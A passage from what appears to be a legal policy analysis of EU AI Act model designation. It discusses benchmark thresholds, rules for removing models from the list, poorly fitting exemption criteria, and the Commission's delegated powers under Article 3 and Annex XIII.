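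Under the proposal, legislators would still have to set the minimum benchmark score for the list and either fix it or create a procedure for raising it. This is the same choice as between the static and dynamic readings, but legislators could make it openly, as a matter of policy. They could also add a rule for removing models, for example that a model stays on the list until its provider withdraws it or its users fall below a set number.

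Some of the suggested criteria also fit the risk poorly. Limiting the list to models released after a certain date would exempt the neglected older models that worried Hacker and colleagues in their draft. An exemption for small providers would help start-ups, but the size of the company that made a model doesn't affect what an attacker can do after downloading it.

The Commission can't make this change by itself, because its delegated powers don't extend to the definitions in Article 3. It could use those powers to make weaker models easier to designate, by adding criteria to Annex XIII such as downloads of open weights or use in critical infrastructure.
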